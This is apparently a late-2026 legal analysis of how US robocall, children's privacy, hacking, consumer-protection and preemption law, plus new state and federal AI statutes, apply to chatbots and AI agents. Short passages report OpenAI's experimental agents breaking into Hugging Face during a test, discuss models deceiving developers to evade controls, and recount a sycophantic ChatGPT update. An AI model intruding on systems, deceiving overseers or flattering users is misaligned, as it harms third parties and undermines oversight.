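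In January 2024, shortly before New Hampshire's presidential primary, thousands of voters received calls in an imitation of President Biden's voice that urged them not to vote. On February 8 the FCC announced a unanimous ruling that a voice generated by AI is "artificial" under the 1991 act. The agency was interpreting existing words, so the ruling took effect at once. Its own rules already required companies that make sales calls with such voices to get written consent, identify themselves and offer a way to opt out. (The FCC fined the political consultant behind the Biden calls $6 million, but for disguising the number they came from.)

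The Supreme Court weakened rulings like this one in June 2025, in *McLaughlin Chiropractic Associates v. McKesson*. A clinic had sued McKesson over unwanted fax advertisements. During the case the FCC decided that the act did not cover faxes received through online services, and the lower courts treated that decision as binding. The Supreme Court held, six to three, that trial judges in such suits must interpret the act for themselves and give the agency's view only respect. *Loper Bright* had already ended one kind of deference to agencies. *McLaughlin* ended a separate rule that required trial judges to follow an FCC order if nobody had challenged it in an appeals court in time.

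A company sued over calls from an AI agent can now argue that the FCC misread the act. Its best argument is that Congress was thinking of machines that recited a message and couldn't respond, while an AI agent holds a conversation. This is weak, because Congress prohibited artificial voices as well as prerecorded ones, and a synthetic voice is artificial in the ordinary sense of the word. Judges have also applied the act to interactive calls. In *Braver v. NorthStar Alarm Services* (2019), human operators listened to the people they called and answered by clicking on recorded clips. A federal judge in Oklahoma held that these were prerecorded calls even though a person chose each clip. No appeals court appears to have ruled on a conversational AI agent.

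*McLaughlin* may matter more for the consent rules, because the FCC, not the act, requires written consent. In *Bradford v. Sovereign Pest Control* (2026), the Fifth Circuit, which covers Texas, Louisiana and Mississippi, held that the act does not require written consent even for prerecorded sales calls. On that reasoning, a Texas company could have an AI agent phone customers who had agreed orally or given it their number for a related purpose. The same calls would be riskier in states where courts still follow the FCC.

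Proving that a voice was artificial gets harder as the technology improves. Plaintiffs in robocall suits have traditionally pointed to a flat tone, an odd pause or a reply that ignored what they had just said. A good AI agent shows none of these signs, and the person called rarely knows what software the caller used. A judge may dismiss the suit before the plaintiff can ask the company about it.

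The act's damages of $500 per call can also add up to enormous totals. In *Wakefield v. ViSalus*, a jury found that a company selling diet products had made 1,850,440 unlawful prerecorded calls, which came to about $925 million in damages. The Ninth Circuit upheld the finding in 2022 but told the trial judge to consider whether a total that large was unconstitutionally severe. Wiretap defendants facing huge totals can raise the same constitutional objection.

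A newer question is how the ban on artificial voices applies to assistants that phone people on a user's behalf. If an assistant books a table by calling a restaurant's ordinary business line, the ban normally does not apply. If the owner takes bookings on a mobile phone, it does, and the caller has to argue that the owner agreed to such calls by publishing the number. A single reservation is far from the mass advertising Congress was trying to stop in 1991, but the act has no exception for small numbers of calls.

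### Children under 13

COPPA, the federal children's privacy act, covers companies whose services are aimed at children under 13 and companies that actually know a particular user is under 13. Before collecting a child's personal information, a company must explain what it will do with the information and get a parent's consent, using a method reasonably designed to confirm that the person consenting is the parent. It must also let parents see and delete the information, keep it secure, and collect only what the child needs to provide to take part.

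Federal children's privacy law clearly covers a talking toy or a homework tutor for eight-year-olds. A child may tell the chatbot her name, her school and what frightens her, and the company stores all of it with an identifier for her account. Under a small exception in the FTC's rule, a company may convert a child's spoken words into text without a parent's consent if it deletes the recording immediately and uses it for nothing else.

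The FTC revised its children's privacy rule in 2025, and companies had to comply with most of the changes by April 22, 2026. A company must now get separate consent from a parent before disclosing a child's information to another company, unless the disclosure is integral to the service. In explaining the changes, the FTC said that disclosure to train AI isn't integral. Suppose a homework tutor chatbot runs on a model rented from a larger company. The tutor has to send the child's question to that company to get an answer, so that disclosure is part of the service. Letting the larger company keep the question to train its next model requires separate consent, which a parent can refuse while still allowing the tutor to answer.

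The separate consent rule doesn't apply when the tutor's maker trains its own model, because the maker discloses nothing to another company. The maker still has to tell parents about this use of children's conversations and get their general consent. It may keep the data only as long as reasonably necessary for the purpose it collected them for, and never indefinitely. Amazon agreed to pay $25 million in 2023 after the government accused it of keeping children's Alexa recordings for years, partly to improve its speech recognition. Deleting recordings doesn't remove what a model has learned from them, but in a 2022 settlement the FTC made the company formerly called Weight Watchers destroy algorithms it had built with data from children who used its diet app. Both cases settled, so no court has decided how far that remedy can go.

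The difficult cases involve services meant for older users. OpenAI's terms bar children under 13 from ChatGPT, which isn't designed for them. In its suit against OpenAI, Florida alleges that tens of thousands of children under 13 in the state use it anyway. That may well be true, but OpenAI could know that many children use ChatGPT without knowing that any particular user is a child. Florida's case would be stronger if it found accounts whose users had told ChatGPT they were in fourth grade, and evidence that OpenAI had noticed. Software that estimates users' ages may eventually produce such evidence, but OpenAI's distinguishes adults from people under 18, and the act doesn't cover 15-year-olds. Character.AI is easier to accuse of aiming at children, given Kentucky's allegation that it hosted characters named after those in *Paw Patrol* and *Bluey*.

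A state attorney general who sues under COPPA must do so in federal court and normally has to notify the FTC first. Florida's attorney general, James Uthmeier, instead based a state-law claim on the federal standard so that he could stay in state court. COPPA makes a breach of the FTC's children's privacy rule an unfair or deceptive practice under the FTC Act, and a breach of FTC rules violates Florida's trade practices act. Uthmeier can therefore prove the federal breach in a Florida court and ask for Florida's penalties.

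OpenAI may object that COPPA bars states from imposing liability that is "inconsistent" with it. In *Jones v. Google*, a suit over the tracking of children on YouTube, the Ninth Circuit held that state-law claims may go ahead if they target the same conduct that COPPA forbids. Florida's courts don't have to follow that decision. Uthmeier's claim is still easy to defend on this point because he copied the federal standard, but it will be harder to prove what OpenAI knew about its youngest users.

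### Agents that visit other companies' websites

Some chatbots now act on other companies' websites, which raises the question of who is responsible for the visit under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act of 1986, the main federal law against hacking. Amazon sued Perplexity over the Assistant, an AI agent in its Comet browser that shops in users' password-protected Amazon accounts at their request, allegedly without identifying itself. A trial judge blocked the Assistant on March 9, 2026, reasoning that users' permission was not enough without Amazon's (Cooley's *Ninth Circuit Rules on AI Agent 'Access' to Third-Party Websites Under CFAA* (2026)). On August 4 the Ninth Circuit threw out that order because Amazon was unlikely to win. It held that the user, not the AI tool, "accesses" the site, which Ropes & Gray's *Tool or Intruder* (2026) calls a question of first impression. The court wrote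 of the Assistant that "it is a tool, not a person for statutory purposes" (quoted by ZwillGen). Lin had also treated Google's software as a tool in *Ambriz*, but there Google was using it. The digital rights group EFF, which had urged this result, also stresses that Perplexity's users operate the Assistant. That reasoning is of little use when an agent goes somewhere its user never sent it, or has no user at all, as when OpenAI's experimental agents broke into Hugging Face.

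## Can federal agencies use these statutes to block state AI laws?

Since late 2025 the Trump administration has argued that the FTC Act and the Communications Act, which Congress wrote to restrain companies, displace some state AI laws. The argument looks weak for both statutes. A company can usually obey a state AI law without breaking the FTC Act's ban on deception, because it can tell customers what it has done. The FCC's clearest power to override states protects telecommunications services, and chatbots are not telecommunications services. As of early December 2026, no court appears to have ruled on the argument under either statute. Congress could displace state AI laws by passing a statute, but it has not done so.

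### Executive Order 14365

President Trump signed the order, published in the Federal Register as *Ensuring a National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence* (2025), on December 11, 2025. It says that 50 different state regimes are hard to comply with, particularly for start-ups, and that some states regulate beyond their borders. It also says that states are making companies build ideological bias into their models. Its example is a Colorado law against "algorithmic discrimination", which it says may force a model to give false results so that it treats protected groups alike.

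A president can't cancel a state law by executive order, so the order relies on agencies. Section 7 of the order required the FTC's chairman to issue a policy statement within 90 days on how Section 5 of the FTC Act applies to AI models. The statement had to explain when Section 5 preempts state laws that require "alterations to the truthful outputs of AI models", which assumes that it can preempt them. Section 6 of the order required the FCC's chairman to start a proceeding on whether to adopt a federal reporting and disclosure standard for AI models that would preempt conflicting state laws.

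The order also required the attorney general to set up a task force whose only job is to challenge state AI laws. It required the Commerce Department to list the "onerous" ones, and states with laws on the list would lose access to some federal broadband funds. It asked White House advisers to draft legislation, which was not to preempt lawful state rules on child safety. That exception applies only to the draft legislation, so the order does not stop the task force from suing over a state law that protects children from chatbots.

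### When federal law displaces state law

The Constitution makes federal law supreme over state law. Congress can displace state law by saying so in a statute or by regulating a subject so thoroughly that it leaves states no room. Congress did neither in the FTC Act, which has long operated alongside state consumer protection acts.

That leaves conflict preemption, which applies if a company cannot obey both state and federal law, or if the state law is an obstacle to what Congress was trying to achieve. In fields that states have traditionally regulated, such as consumer protection, courts presume that Congress did not mean to displace state law unless its intent to do so is clear.

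*Wyeth v. Levine* (2009) shows how hard it can be to prove that state law conflicts with federal law. Diana Levine lost her forearm after a clinic injected her with an anti-nausea drug, and a jury found that the maker, Wyeth, should have warned more strongly against that method of injection. Wyeth argued that it could not comply with both the verdict and federal law, because the Food and Drug Administration had approved the label. The Supreme Court disagreed because federal rules let Wyeth strengthen the warning on its own. The Court also gave no weight to the agency's view that state suits like Levine's conflicted with its work, partly because the agency had announced that view without letting the states comment.

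Ten years later, in *Merck v. Albrecht*, the Court added that an agency can displace state law only through actions that carry the force of law. A formal rule can do that, but a policy statement ordinarily cannot, because it only tells the public how an agency plans to use its existing powers.

### The FTC's proposed statement

On July 1, 2026, almost four months after the order's deadline, the FTC voted 2-0 to approve a proposed *Policy Statement Concerning the Suppression of Accuracy in Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2026). The proposal was open for comments until July 31.

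The FTC views AI companies' slogans, such as "Like an expert in your pocket", as a promise that a system will try to give the best answer it can. Users believe the promise, and the proposal cites a report that they accept answers without checking them more than 90% of the time. A company that secretly trains its system to pursue some other goal therefore misleads them about something that matters, which is deception under Section 5.

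The FTC says a company that secretly steers its system to comply with a state law still deceives its users, because good motives are no defence. A state law that requires such steering therefore requires a breach of Section 5. When it announced the proposal, the FTC said such a law is "impliedly preempted to the extent it conflicts with a federal ...".

Arnold & Porter's *FTC's Proposed Policy Statement on AI Accuracy* (2026), a law firm's analysis, explains that hallucinations caused by the limits of the technology would not count as deception under the proposal, but lying about how often they happen would. The FTC's example of deception is a model that distorts answers to factual questions to correct what its developer regards as historical injustices. A company can avoid liability by telling people what its system aims at, but the notice must be prominent and persistent enough to change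 what they expect. A sentence buried in the terms of service is not enough, nor is a single notice that later marketing contradicts.

The main target is Colorado, whose 2024 act required developers and users of AI to take care to prevent discrimination in decisions about things like jobs and loans. Elon Musk's xAI and the Justice Department both sued over it. On May 14, 2026, before any court had ruled, the state replaced the act with a narrower version based on notices (Broadband Breakfast, *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI*, 2026). The FTC published its proposal after Colorado had repealed the rules that prompted it (Sequeira, *Trump administration targets state AI laws over ideology*, 2026). The FTC says the new version raises similar concerns because an AI company might still be liable for discrimination that results from a customer's use of its product.

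On November 29, Broadband Breakfast was still calling the statement "proposed", and the FTC does not appear to have adopted a final version since.

### A hiring assistant that Colorado might require

Suppose an employer in Denver uses a chatbot to choose which applicants to interview. Of 100 men and 100 women, the chatbot picks 40 men and 24 women, so the women's selection rate is 60% of the men's. Federal guidelines have long treated a ratio below 80% as a warning sign of disparate impact, which occurs when a seemingly neutral method puts one group at a disadvantage. The developer, worried about liability in Colorado, adjusts the chatbot. It now picks 34 men and 30 women, raising the ratio to 88%.

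Much depends on what the developer changed. If the assistant had been marking people down for gaps in employment, and those gaps don't predict how well someone does the job, the adjustment makes the ranking more accurate, which serves the aims of both the state law and the FTC. If the developer added points to every woman's score, the FTC's complaint makes more sense. But federal civil rights law has forbidden employers to adjust scores on employment tests by sex since 1991, so a court would be reluctant to read Colorado's law as requiring it.

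The hardest case is in between, where the gaps predict performance slightly but the developer tells the assistant to ignore them anyway. The ranking then becomes a little less accurate and much more balanced.

If the developer advertises that the assistant ranks people "purely on predicted performance" and doesn't disclose that other factors affect the ranking, the FTC has a good case, because the claim is false and would matter to an employer. A Colorado law would not excuse the false claim. In *Spiegel v. FTC* (1976), an appeals court upheld an FTC order against a mail-order company that sued distant customers in Illinois courts, even assuming that Illinois law allowed the suits.

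The case is much weaker if the developer advertises only that its assistant "finds great candidates". Employers can themselves be sued for disparate impact, so a reasonable employer may expect, and even want, a tool that tries to avoid it. The FTC would need evidence of how employers understood the claim.

Suppose the developer prints a line above every list: "This ranking ignores employment gaps to reduce differences between men and women." The employer then knows how the ranking works, so it is not deceptive, and the developer still does what Colorado wants. The two laws no longer conflict. Sayyed's (2026) *Comment of Bilal Sayyed on the Federal Trade Commission's Proposed Policy Statement* makes this argument against the proposal. Sayyed ran the FTC's policy planning office from 2018 to 2021, during Trump's first term, and he agrees with the agency that AI companies must obey Section 5.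 But he thinks the agency's own rule on disclosure undermines its claim about preemption. Like Wyeth, the developer can satisfy both laws by telling people more. The FTC would have a real conflict only if a state required the steering and also banned companies from disclosing it.

The FTC could fall back on obstacle preemption. Arnold & Porter suggests that it might argue that laws like Colorado's make secret distortion more likely, because they push developers into changes that are hard to explain fully. This argument has some merit, since a language model can have thousands of small adjustments, and an applicant whom the assistant rejects never sees the notice on the employer's screen. But the FTC accepts that companies can cure the problem by disclosure, which makes it awkward to argue that disclosure is impractical. The proposal also does not make clear whether a general statement, such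 as "designed to comply with anti-discrimination law", would be enough.

The same reasoning would apply to a state law requiring companion chatbots to give a crisis line number whenever a teenager mentions suicide. The teenager did not ask for the number, so in a sense the company has steered the conversation. The proposal exempts cybersecurity limits and refusals to produce content that the First Amendment does not protect, but a crisis message is neither. However, the FTC concedes that systems often pursue several aims at once in ways that people expect. Few users would feel deceived by a crisis number, and a company could announce the practice in advance.

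### Objections to the FTC's method

Even a real conflict might not be enough, because the FTC used a policy statement, which the law firm BCLP (2026) describes as normally an agency's least binding form of guidance. BCLP found it curious that the FTC had asked for comments on one. The request answers one of the Supreme Court's criticisms in *Wyeth*, since it gave the states a chance to respond, but it does not give the statement the force of law. Sayyed argues that if the FTC wants a binding obligation with preemptive effect, it must use the slow rulemaking procedure that Congress prescribed. He adds that a court would interpret Section 5 for itself after *Loper Bright*.

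He also objects that the FTC's main evidence for its suspicion that companies train models to distort facts is one news report about an Anthropic employee's remarks. That is hard to reconcile with the Commission's decision to set aside the Rytr order partly for lack of evidence.

In *California State Board of Optometry v. FTC* (1990), a federal appeals court struck down an FTC rule against state restrictions on how optometrists could run their businesses, including bans on working for retail chains. Congress gave the FTC power over "persons, partnerships, or corporations", and the court held that a state making law is none of these. The current proposal instead threatens companies and leaves preemption to follow, but the result would be much the same for a state that wanted to enforce its law.

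Other critics object on free speech grounds. In a joint comment, Public Knowledge, Fight for the Future and EFF (2026) argued that the proposal would make the FTC judge which AI outputs are accurate enough, a judgment that depends on viewpoint. The FTC would probably reply that it is only policing misleading claims by sellers. That reply works for an advertisement about "predicted performance" but less well for a summary of a disputed historical event, where nobody can say which account is accurate. FTC Chairman Ferguson himself invoked the First Amendment when he opposed the Snap complaint.

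EPIC (2026) argued that obeying a law passed to protect consumers does not deceive them. In *AI Policy Statement, Matter No. P264200* (2026), the Lawyers' Committee for Civil Rights Under Law and eight other civil rights groups also urged the FTC to withdraw the proposal.

The administration might do better to attack state laws directly under the First Amendment. In March 2026, in *Chiles v. Salazar*, the Supreme Court ruled against Colorado over a law restricting what licensed counsellors may say in talk therapy. It held that the law regulated speech by viewpoint. If a state dictated the content of a chatbot's answers, a developer could cite that decision, and Sayyed thinks this is the proper route. The developer would still have to show that the output is speech. The executive order's other constitutional argument, that states are regulating interstate commerce, became harder to make in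 2023, when the Court upheld a California law on the sale of pork even though most of the farms it affected were in other states.

### The FCC and Section 253

In September 2025, before the executive order, the FCC opened an inquiry into state and local obstacles to building wireline networks. Among many other questions, it asked whether state AI rules were such an obstacle. It relied on Section 253 of the Communications Act, which Congress added in 1996 to open local telephone markets to competition. At the time, some states still gave one company a monopoly.

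Unlike the FTC Act, Section 253 explicitly gives the FCC the power to preempt. Under it, no state or local requirement may "prohibit or have the effect of prohibiting" anyone from providing a telecommunications service. If the FCC finds a violation after notice and comment, it must preempt the requirement to the extent necessary. Since 1997 the FCC has read this language broadly, asking whether a requirement "materially inhibits" a company's ability to compete. The Ninth Circuit accepted that reading in 2020 in a case about fees and approvals for small wireless antennas, but other courts have required something closer to an actual prohibition.

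That test is generous, but it protects only telecommunications services. For example, a state law that makes a companion app remind children every few hours that they are talking to a machine does not stop a telephone company from connecting calls. In response to the inquiry, twenty-three state attorneys general said that the FCC had no authority to displace state AI laws.

The FCC's argument works better where a telephone company uses AI inside its own network, such as to reroute traffic around a damaged cable. A state law that required a lengthy review before each change to that software might materially inhibit the service. But the FCC would preempt only that application of the law, and chatbot companies would gain nothing. Section 253 also preserves state requirements that are necessary to protect consumers or public safety, so long as they treat competitors alike.

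The FCC might look for authority elsewhere in the Communications Act, but a court has already rejected a similar attempt. When the agency stopped treating broadband as a telecommunications service in 2018, it also tried to bar states from passing their own net neutrality rules. A federal appeals court struck down that ban in *Mozilla v. FCC* (2019), reasoning that an agency without power to regulate a service cannot stop states from regulating it. California's net neutrality law survived a challenge in 2022 for similar reasons. Chatbots are information services, over which the FCC has very little power, so the same reasoning would apply.

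To use the reporting standard in the executive order to preempt state rules on what AI developers must disclose, the FCC would first need the power to require disclosures from those developers, and nothing in the Communications Act clearly gives it that power. As of early December 2026, the agency does not appear to have adopted such a standard or used Section 253 against any state AI law.

### The case for one national standard

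A single national rule could still be better than separate state laws, even though the legal theories for blocking those laws are weak. Matt Schruers, head of the Computer & Communications Industry Association, a trade group, argued for one on December 1, 2026. As an example, he cited online safety laws that require companies to verify users' ages while restricting the personal information they could use to do it (Keith, 2026, *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation*). He also warned that states may define AI products differently, and that some services could withdraw from states where compliance is too hard for a small business.

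The costs of complying with different state laws are real, and they burden a company with five employees more than OpenAI. Large companies often avoid them by following the strictest state's law everywhere, but that gives one legislature a great deal of influence over products used in the other 49 states. Still, differences among state laws do not create a conflict between state and federal law. If two states require different warnings, a company can show both. Even if two state laws contradict each other, federal agencies can block one only if it conflicts with a federal statute.

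Doug Fiefia, a Republican state representative in Utah, spoke against broad preemption at the same event. He wants Washington to deal with catastrophic risks that cross state lines, and he wants states to keep control over matters such as children's safety, deepfakes and fraud. EPIC's director, Alan Butler, accepted that a federal law could bring consistency but said it should match the strongest state protections.

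States may weaken or withdraw AI legislation without any ruling. Colorado weakened its act while two suits were pending, but the suits may not be the reason, because businesses had been asking for changes since 2024. Earlier in 2026, Fiefia withdrew his bill, which would have required AI companies to publish safety protocols and report incidents, but he plans to reintroduce it.

### Preemption bills in Congress

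Agencies probably cannot block state AI laws, but Congress could do so directly. In May 2025 the House passed a ten-year ban on enforcing most state AI laws as part of a budget bill, but the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove it. In March 2026 the White House asked for a "minimally burdensome national standard". Bullis (2026), in *Congress wrestles with AI development. Here are five bills to watch*, counted dozens of AI bills in the two chambers by September, though many did not address preemption.

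The leading preemption bill comes from Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat. Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) covered their first version in June. Fiefia objects that "Three years is a lifetime in AI". They then introduced the FRONTIER Act, which would stop states from placing new obligations on AI developers for risk transparency, outside audits and incident reporting.

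Democrats won the Senate in the November 3 elections and were projected to take the House. Rijo (2026), in *Democrats win Congress*, concludes that Republicans won't be able to pass their version of preemption for at least two years, but Democrats can't easily pass theirs either, because Trump can veto it and most bills need 60 votes in the Senate. Bills that have not passed lapse when the new Congress meets in January 2027, so Obernolte and Trahan will have to start again.

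On November 19 Trahan proposed "floor preemption", under which a federal law would replace weaker state laws but leave stronger ones in place. If the federal law gave developers 15 days to report a serious incident, it would replace a state's 30-day deadline but not a three-day one. Many comparisons would be harder. A state might require faster reports but cover fewer kinds of incident, and someone would have to decide whether its law was more protective overall.

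The FRONTIER Act would have little effect on the lawsuits against chatbot companies. It preserves generally applicable law, which should include product liability and the consumer protection acts that Kentucky, Florida and California have used, and it separately preserves protections for minors. The most likely dispute would be over remedies. If California won its case over the Hugging Face attack and asked the judge to make OpenAI report future incidents, OpenAI could argue that the order was in effect a new reporting obligation. The state would respond that the order was based on a general unfair competition law, which the bill preserves.

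## Which chatbot harms do the old laws miss?

The old laws work best when a company has lied to its customers or when its chatbot has injured a particular user. They work badly when the victim never dealt with the company, when a chatbot does a little harm to many people, or when a model is dangerous but has not yet hurt anyone.

Statutes written since 2025 help show where the gaps in older law are, because a new duty suggests that legislators did not think companies already owed it. But legislators also pass laws to spare people a long wait for the courts, or to show voters that they are doing something.

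### Companion chatbots

The California Legislature's *Companion chatbots* (2025), or Senate Bill 243, defines a companion chatbot as an AI system that gives human-like replies and can meet a user's social needs over repeated conversations. It exempts bots that only handle customer service or office work, video game characters that can discuss only the game, and simple voice assistants. ChatGPT probably counts as a companion chatbot, since people use it for much more than office work.

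Most of the act took effect on January 1, 2026, according to the law firm Bass, Berry & Sims. If a reasonable person would mistake the chatbot for a human, the operator must say it is artificial. The operator must also have a published protocol for preventing content that encourages suicide or self-harm, and must refer users who express suicidal thoughts to a crisis service. If the operator knows a user is a minor, it must remind them to take a break at least every three hours and take reasonable measures to stop the chatbot from producing sexual images or telling the minor to engage in sexual conduct.

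SB 243's requirement to tell users that a chatbot is artificial adds little, because a company already risks a deception claim if it lets reasonable users believe they are talking to a person. The law's suicide protocol does fill a gap. OpenAI can cite the California ruling that pastors had no duty to refer a suicidal young man to a psychiatrist, but SB 243 imposes a similar duty directly on companion chatbot operators. California also presumes that a defendant was negligent if it broke a safety law and the violation caused the kind of injury the law aims to prevent.

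An injured user can sue for her actual losses or $1,000 per violation, whichever is more. Suppose a company knows a girl is 15 but never sends her a reminder, though she chats for four hours on each of 60 evenings. If a court counted one violation per evening, she could claim $60,000 without proving how much she had lost. She would still have to show that the missing reminders caused her some injury, which is hard if she would have ignored them.

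The act does much less about dependence. The California Legislature's *SB 243* (2025), an analysis for the state assembly, gives emotional manipulation as the bill's main concern, but the final text doesn't forbid it. In the earlier example of a teenager who talks to a companion for three hours most evenings, the operator only has to give her one reminder a night, and the character may still beg her to stay. An early draft would have restricted rewards at unpredictable intervals, which keep people playing slot machines, but legislators removed that restriction. New York passed a law on companion chatbots earlier in 2025 with similar transparency and safety provisions, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *Understanding the New Wave of Chatbot Legislation* (2025).

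### Fake intimate images

The old laws can miss even an obvious harm, as they do with fake nude pictures. The usual privacy claim covers the publication of true private facts, and a fake picture doesn't reveal any. Defamation requires a statement that people would take as fact, so someone who labels the picture as AI-generated has a defence. The website that hosts the picture can rely on Section 230 even after the victim complains.

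The federal Take It Down Act, which President Trump signed on May 19, 2025, makes it a crime to knowingly publish real or synthetic intimate images of people without their consent (Bushey and Zweifel-Keegan, *TAKE IT DOWN Act*, 2026). Since May 19, 2026, websites and apps that host users' content have also had to remove such an image, along with known identical copies, within 48 hours of a valid request, according to the FTC (2026). Section 230 had spared them this duty. The penalty for failing to comply is $53,088 per violation, according to Orrick's *Nonconsensual Intimate Images Online* (2026). The FTC can seek this penalty for a first violation, which it normally can't do under Section 5 alone.

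These duties apply only once a picture is published, so they don't cover a man who asks a chatbot to undress a colleague in a photograph and keeps the result on his phone. The chatbot company may not be covered either, if its service gives pictures only to the person who asked for them and has no forum where users post. The act more clearly covers Grok's pictures when they appear on X. The colleague also can't sue for damages under the act. The deepfake bill that stalled in the House would let victims sue, but Mollenkamp reports that it would require an intent to disclose the picture if nobody has shared it.

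### Frontier models

California's Senate Bill 53 and New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act cover the companies that build the most powerful models. These companies also run the best-known chatbots. Both laws apply even before a model goes on sale if it may be dangerous.

*California Senate Bill 53* (AGORA, 2025) defines a frontier model as one trained with more than 10^26 computing operations, and puts its heaviest duties on developers with annual revenue above $500 million. These developers must publish and follow a framework for managing catastrophic risk, which is the risk that a single incident will kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause more than $1 billion in damage. One example is a cyberattack that a model carries out without meaningful human oversight.

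The framework must cover models that the developer uses only internally. The developer must also send the state regular summaries of the risks from internal use, report critical safety incidents within 15 days, and not retaliate against safety staff who report serious dangers. Only the attorney general can seek the act's civil penalties, which reach $1 million per violation, but safety staff can sue a developer that retaliates against them.

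SB 53 therefore covers the internal use of unreleased models, which Florida's trade practices act probably does not. Even so, OpenAI may not have had to report the Hugging Face attack under SB 53, although California is suing over it. A loss of control counts as a critical safety incident only if it causes death or bodily injury, and the attack apparently caused neither. Harm from a catastrophic risk also counts, but the attack did nowhere near a billion dollars of damage. The remaining category covers models that deceive their own developer to get around its controls, but only if the deception materially increases catastrophic risk and occurs outside an evaluation designed to elicit it. OpenAI would point out that its agents were in a test. The state could reply that the test was not designed to find out whether they would deceive OpenAI.

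New York's version, the *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* (New York State Senate, 2026), takes effect on January 1, 2027. It defines an incident the same way California's law does, but the New York State Senate's *S. 8828* gives developers only 72 hours to report one. Large developers must also file a statement every two years naming their main owners, and must pay a share of the state's costs of running the scheme. Penalties reach $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. The act does not let private plaintiffs sue under it.

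The version of the RAISE Act that New York's legislature passed in June 2025 would have barred companies from releasing a frontier model that created "an unreasonable risk of critical harm", according to eWeek's *AI Accountability Takes Center Stage as New York Approves RAISE Act*. The final act has no such prohibition, and its maximum penalties are 90% lower, according to Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California*. A developer that publishes a weak framework and follows it could therefore comply with both New York's and California's laws. If the model then hurt someone, the victim would have to rely on negligence and the other old laws, which both acts leave in place.

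### Bills in Congress

The AI LEAD Act, which Senators Richard Durbin and Josh Hawley introduced in September 2025, would settle by statute whether a chatbot is a product. In a Senate Judiciary Committee announcement, Hawley compared AI to a defective toy car, whose maker parents can already sue. The U.S. Senate's *AI LEAD Act* (2025) would create a federal claim for harm from AI systems, even for people who had not bought anything. Harm includes mental anguish and damage to reputation, so the plumber in the earlier example could argue that a product defect led the chatbot to invent his fraud conviction. A product that violated an applicable safety statute would count as defective for the risks that statute covers.

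The bill is less generous to plaintiffs than California law in one way. Someone who claims that a developer designed its chatbot carelessly would have to prove that a reasonable alternative design existed, unless the actual design was "manifestly unreasonable". In California, once the plaintiff shows that the design caused the injury, the company has to justify the design.

The bill's bankruptcy provision would not have solved the problem Character.AI's users face. It lets a claimant recover from the business that deploys an AI system when the system's developer is insolvent, but with Character.AI, the insolvent company is the one that ran the app. The law firm Barnes & Thornburg notes that the bill would apply to harm that happened before it passed, which raises questions of fairness and due process.

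The AI LEAD Act gained two sponsors in March 2026 but had received no votes by August, according to the bill tracker PolicyRisk. Durbin retires in January, when unpassed bills lapse. Another bill from the same two senators has a better chance. Mollenkamp reports that it would let more victims of child sexual abuse sue platforms that recklessly facilitated the abuse, and that senators have put it into an amendment to the annual defence bill.

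The GUARD Act addresses companion chatbots for minors more directly than SB 243 does. It would bar companies from offering them to minors and require every chatbot to tell users that it is not human and has no professional credentials, according to The Record's *Senate Judiciary advances bill that would bar minors from interacting with AI*. The FTC would no longer have to prove under Section 5 that companions for teenagers do more harm than good, because Congress would already have made that judgement. Civil liberties and privacy groups say the bill's language is too broad. A court might also ask, as the Supreme Court did about violent video games, whether the evidence of harm justifies a ban.

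The committee approved it unanimously. It went to the full Senate on May 11 (U.S. Senate, *Guidelines for User Age-verification and Responsible Dialogue Act of 2026*, 2026), but no floor vote appears to have followed. Several senators have called the House's own package of online safety bills "toothless", according to Law360's *Senate Version Of Kids' Online Safety Legislation Clears Panel*.

Bills on Section 230 would remove a defence without adding a duty. The best known, introduced by Hawley and Senator Richard Blumenthal in 2023, would have denied companies Section 230 protection against claims where the underlying conduct involves the service's use or provision of generative AI. Senator Ted Cruz blocked an attempt to pass it without a vote that December, and it lapsed when that Congress ended. It would have changed the result in the plumber's case mainly if the chatbot had copied the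 accusation accurately from a newspaper, since the company is already exposed to liability if the model made it up. The plumber would still have had to prove defamation.

### Five kinds of harm

The table sorts harms from the best fit with the old laws to the worst. Its examples are hypothetical.

| Harm | Example | What is missing | Newer statute |
|---|---|---|---|
| False marketing | A company falsely tells parents that its free chatbot is safe for teenagers | A sale, if the parents want to sue | None, but attorneys general can already sue |
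| Injury to a user | A girl comes to depend on a companion, stops seeing friends and fails her school year | Physical injury | SB 243, in part |
| Injury to a third party | A swindler uses a chatbot to imitate a man's voice and takes $9,000 from his grandmother | A duty to the grandmother | Take It Down Act, for intimate images only |
| Harm spread thinly | An overly agreeable model encourages some users to stop taking their medicine | Proof of whom it harmed | None |
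| Danger before release | A company finds that its unreleased model can help someone make a pathogen, and tells nobody | Any sale or injury | SB 53 and the RAISE Act |

The old laws forbid false marketing, but they limit who can sue over it. California's Unfair Competition Law requires private plaintiffs to show that they lost money or property, which parents who paid nothing will struggle to do.

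Product liability mainly compensates physical injury and property damage, and courts allow claims for emotional harm alone only in limited circumstances. The girl in the example has suffered a serious loss, but it may not qualify for compensation. A family whose child has died can easily prove injury but must still prove that the chatbot caused the death.

**Injury to a third party.** The grandmother was never the chatbot company's customer, and the swindler's crime intervened between the company's conduct and her loss. Negligence law also rarely compensates strangers who lose only money. She may have a claim under the Telephone Consumer Protection Act because the swindler called her with an artificial voice, but it would normally be against him, not the company, and he is probably untraceable. The FTC is less likely to pursue a toolmaker that did not know what its customer was doing now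 that it has set aside the Rytr order.

**Harm spread thinly.** In April 2025, OpenAI withdrew a ChatGPT update within days because it flattered users too much. OpenAI later acknowledged that the update had also validated users' doubts and urged them towards impulsive actions.

Suppose that in an ordinary month, 20,000 users stop taking a prescribed medicine after discussing it with a chatbot, and that a flattering version of the chatbot raises the number to 21,000. If stopping was a mistake, the new version harmed 1,000 people. But a plaintiff usually has to prove that the defendant more likely than not caused her injury, and the chance that any one of the 21,000 stopped because of the new version is only 1,000 in 21,000, or about 5%. If all 21,000 sued with only these figures as evidence, they would all lose, including the 1,000 harmed by the new version.

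Judges have occasionally relaxed the rules on proof. In *Sindell v. Abbott Laboratories* (1980), women sued over DES, a drug their mothers had taken while pregnant, but could not tell which company had made the pills. The California Supreme Court let them recover from manufacturers according to each one's share of the market. But the 21,000 users, unlike these women, could not show that the update had injured them. Section 5 suits this problem better than private claims do, because the FTC can use statistics to prove an injury to users as a group. However, the agency could usually get only an order about the company's future conduct.

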